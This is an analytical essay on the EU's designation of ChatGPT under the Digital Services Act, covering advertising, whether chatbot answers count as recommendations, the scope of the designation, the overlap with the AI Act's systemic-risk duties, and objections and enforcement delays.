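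Advertising will be an early test. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) notes that OpenAI had only recently begun to show adverts in ChatGPT in 31 European countries. OpenAI says it labels the adverts, keeps them apart from the answers and doesn't let them influence what the model writes. It will now have to publish a repository of them. That should help outsiders see who is advertising, but it won't show whether an answer described a sponsor's rivals coldly. Labels did little to protect the book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

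### Is a generated answer a recommendation?

Article 38 affects ChatGPT only if ChatGPT contains a recommender system. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University asks when a chatbot can be said to contain one.

The Council of the European Union's text of the Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a recommender system as an automated system "used by an online platform" to suggest specific information to users, or to decide its order or prominence, including in response to a search. Because the DSA defines search engines separately from platforms, a literal reading would mean that a search engine could never have a recommender system, and applying Article 38 to search engines would be pointless. A court would probably read the definition more loosely.

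Even then, the answer depends on the request. If Daniel asks for three step-free hotels in Lisbon, and ChatGPT searches the web, picks three and ranks them, it does the same job as a travel site's recommender. If Maya asks whether she can safely take a second sedative, she gets one answer rather than a list, but ChatGPT has still chosen which web pages to rely on and which to cite. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI in Check* describes such answers as inherently selective and warns that they can steer people towards whatever suits the company running the model. If Ana asks for help with a letter to her landlord, ChatGPT ranks nothing and suggests no existing item, so it would be hard to call the letter a recommendation.

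Fabbri and Salgado, in *Categorizing Algorithmic Recommendations*, propose classifying software by who decides whether to follow its advice and who bears the consequences. If they are the same person, the software is a recommender system. If they are different people, as when a doctor uses it to choose a patient's treatment, it is a decision support system. If the software carries out its own advice, it is an automated decision-making system.

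The test is useful for chatbots that act as agents. ChatGPT makes a recommendation if it suggests a hotel and leaves the choice to Daniel, but an automated decision if it books the room without asking. The test works less well when Maya picks cartoons for her son. Because she decides and he watches, the video app would count as a decision support system, even though it does the same thing for everyone else. The test also depends on the output being some kind of recommendation, which is in doubt for Maya's medical answer.

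If some answers count, OpenAI will have to offer a version without profiling. Bassini expects this could significantly affect a business whose product adapts to its users' conversations. The simplest way to comply would be to switch off the memory of earlier chats. But an LLM can infer a lot about Maya from her current message, and it isn't clear whether that would count as profiling too.

### Does the designation cover the conversation?

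The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because, among other things, it can search the web. OpenAI's user figures cover the search function, while the designation refers simply to "ChatGPT". Commentators disagree about the scope of the decision, and most of the commentary appeared in early September, before the Commission had published the full text.

On the narrow reading, the DSA covers a chatbot's search function and little else. The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026), citing Politico, gives the example of a local election. A request for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Snapchat is a precedent, because the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service. An earlier LSE blog analysis concluded that the rules for platforms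 therefore did not cover Snapchat's chatbot, which users reach through the messaging service.

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks Article 34 covers alongside those of the service itself. OpenAI would then have to assess and reduce the risks of conversation, though perhaps without taking on every other DSA duty for the chat function.

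Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), writing before the designation, give the broadest reading in *Between search and platform*. They argue that a model answering from memory is also a kind of search engine, because it has compressed much of the internet into its parameters and retrieves information from them. This stretches the definition a long way, since the DSA requires searches of, in principle, all websites, and a model working from memory searches none. Lorente and Gardhouse also rely on a passage of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, but that passage applies to a chatbot only "to the extent that" it searches websites, so it supports the narrow reading at least as well.

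Their practical point, that ChatGPT chooses automatically when to search, is stronger. Suppose Maya asks for a sleep clinic nearby, and ChatGPT looks one up. She then writes that she can't cope any more, and it replies without searching. The narrow reading covers only the first exchange, though the second is far more dangerous, and Maya has no reason to notice that anything has changed. A company could even reduce its legal duties by having the model search less often. The "related systems" argument avoids this problem without treating a model's memory as a website index, so it seems the best of the three.

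Paying ChatGPT users can also build custom versions of the chatbot and publish them for others to find. Lorente and Gardhouse think this feature meets the definition of a platform, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use the custom versions. The service a model is part of can matter as much as what the model does. A Commission source told Agence Europe, in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

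### The AI Act's shorter list

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", but the phrase means something different there than in platform law. The Act's code of practice for these models singles out four severe risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission began enforcing it a year later.

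The two lists overlap only in part:

| Harm | Article 34 of the DSA | AI Act code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation of voters | Elections (c) | Named |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Illegal content (a); public security (c) | Named |
| A model that escapes its developer's control | Not listed | Named |
| Worse answers for an ethnic minority | Non-discrimination (b) | Not named |
| Readers lost by news publishers | Media pluralism (b) | Not named |
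| A teenager's dependence on a chatbot | Minors and mental well-being (d) | Not named |
| Energy use; loss of creative work | Not listed | Not named |

Every match in the middle column holds only for the parts of ChatGPT that the designation covers, which is why people disagree about the teenager. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told Politico that the law's strongest obligations don't cover risks from the chatbot itself. Bassini thinks the Commission can now require OpenAI to build in protections for users' mental health, including emergency measures when someone is in immediate danger. Dependence is clearly the kind of risk Article 34 describes, so any gap comes from the definition of the service.

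Where both laws apply, the AI Act's duties attach to the model and the DSA's to the service. An AI developer might therefore test whether its model can manipulate voters, while a DSA auditor would ask whether ChatGPT is affecting an election. In Weidinger and colleagues' scheme, the developer is testing capability and the auditor is testing systemic impact. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns companies that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other.

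The last row contains most of what was new in the generative taxonomies. A lawyer might argue that Article 34 covers some of these harms, because the words "in particular" leave its list of rights open, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also covers working conditions and the freedom to run a business. But Article 34 concerns risks "in the Union", so it would not cover harm to people on other continents who label disturbing material for a model's training. Harms that neither list mentions may come under other rules. Copyright, consumer and data protection law continue to apply, and separate parts of the AI Act ban some manipulative systems and require developers to document a model's energy use.

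### Should the law stretch this far?

The main legal objection is that the DSA was written for neutral intermediaries. Under Article 6, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal material that a user stores there, provided it doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly once it does. The Next Web argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI this protection, by implying that the model's words came from someone else. That seems overstated, because Article 6 protects only information "provided by a recipient of the service", which would cover a user's prompt or custom version much more easily than an answer the model wrote. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't settle who is liable for that answer either.

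Illegal content raises a similar difficulty. Article 34 covers its dissemination, but ChatGPT may write a bomb recipe for one person and show it to nobody else. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that ChatGPT has no reposting or followers to spread such material, but they consider the risk comparable because the model can produce it on demand and adapt it to the reader's level of understanding.

There are also practical objections. In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi cite estimates of a large platform's compliance costs of $150 million to €260 million a year. They worry that this could deter new competitors, though the threshold spares small companies until they grow. They also expect retaliation from the United States, which regards the DSA as discriminatory. And because OpenAI changes its models often, it may have to repeat its assessments far more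 frequently than a conventional search engine would, with little guidance on how to do them.

Schaal and colleagues nevertheless favour designation, partly because they think chatbots reduce traffic to publishers. They cite research showing that people click through to sources 95.7 per cent less often from chatbots than from traditional search. They got this figure through a publishers' trade association, which has an interest in the matter, but vetted researchers could check it under the DSA, which lets them request data from designated services. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

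This kind of access is probably the best argument for stretching the law to cover chatbots, since outsiders otherwise have almost no way to study answers written for one person. Unvetted researchers get only publicly accessible data, and there is very little of it in a service made of private conversations. Whether vetted researchers can study conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web will depend on how the Commission interprets the law's scope.

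Enforcement will also be slow. Schaal and colleagues say a DSA investigation usually takes 18 to 24 months. If the Commission opened one on the day the duties take effect, it would reach a decision between mid-2028 and the start of 2029. By then, OpenAI would probably have replaced the model under investigation several times.
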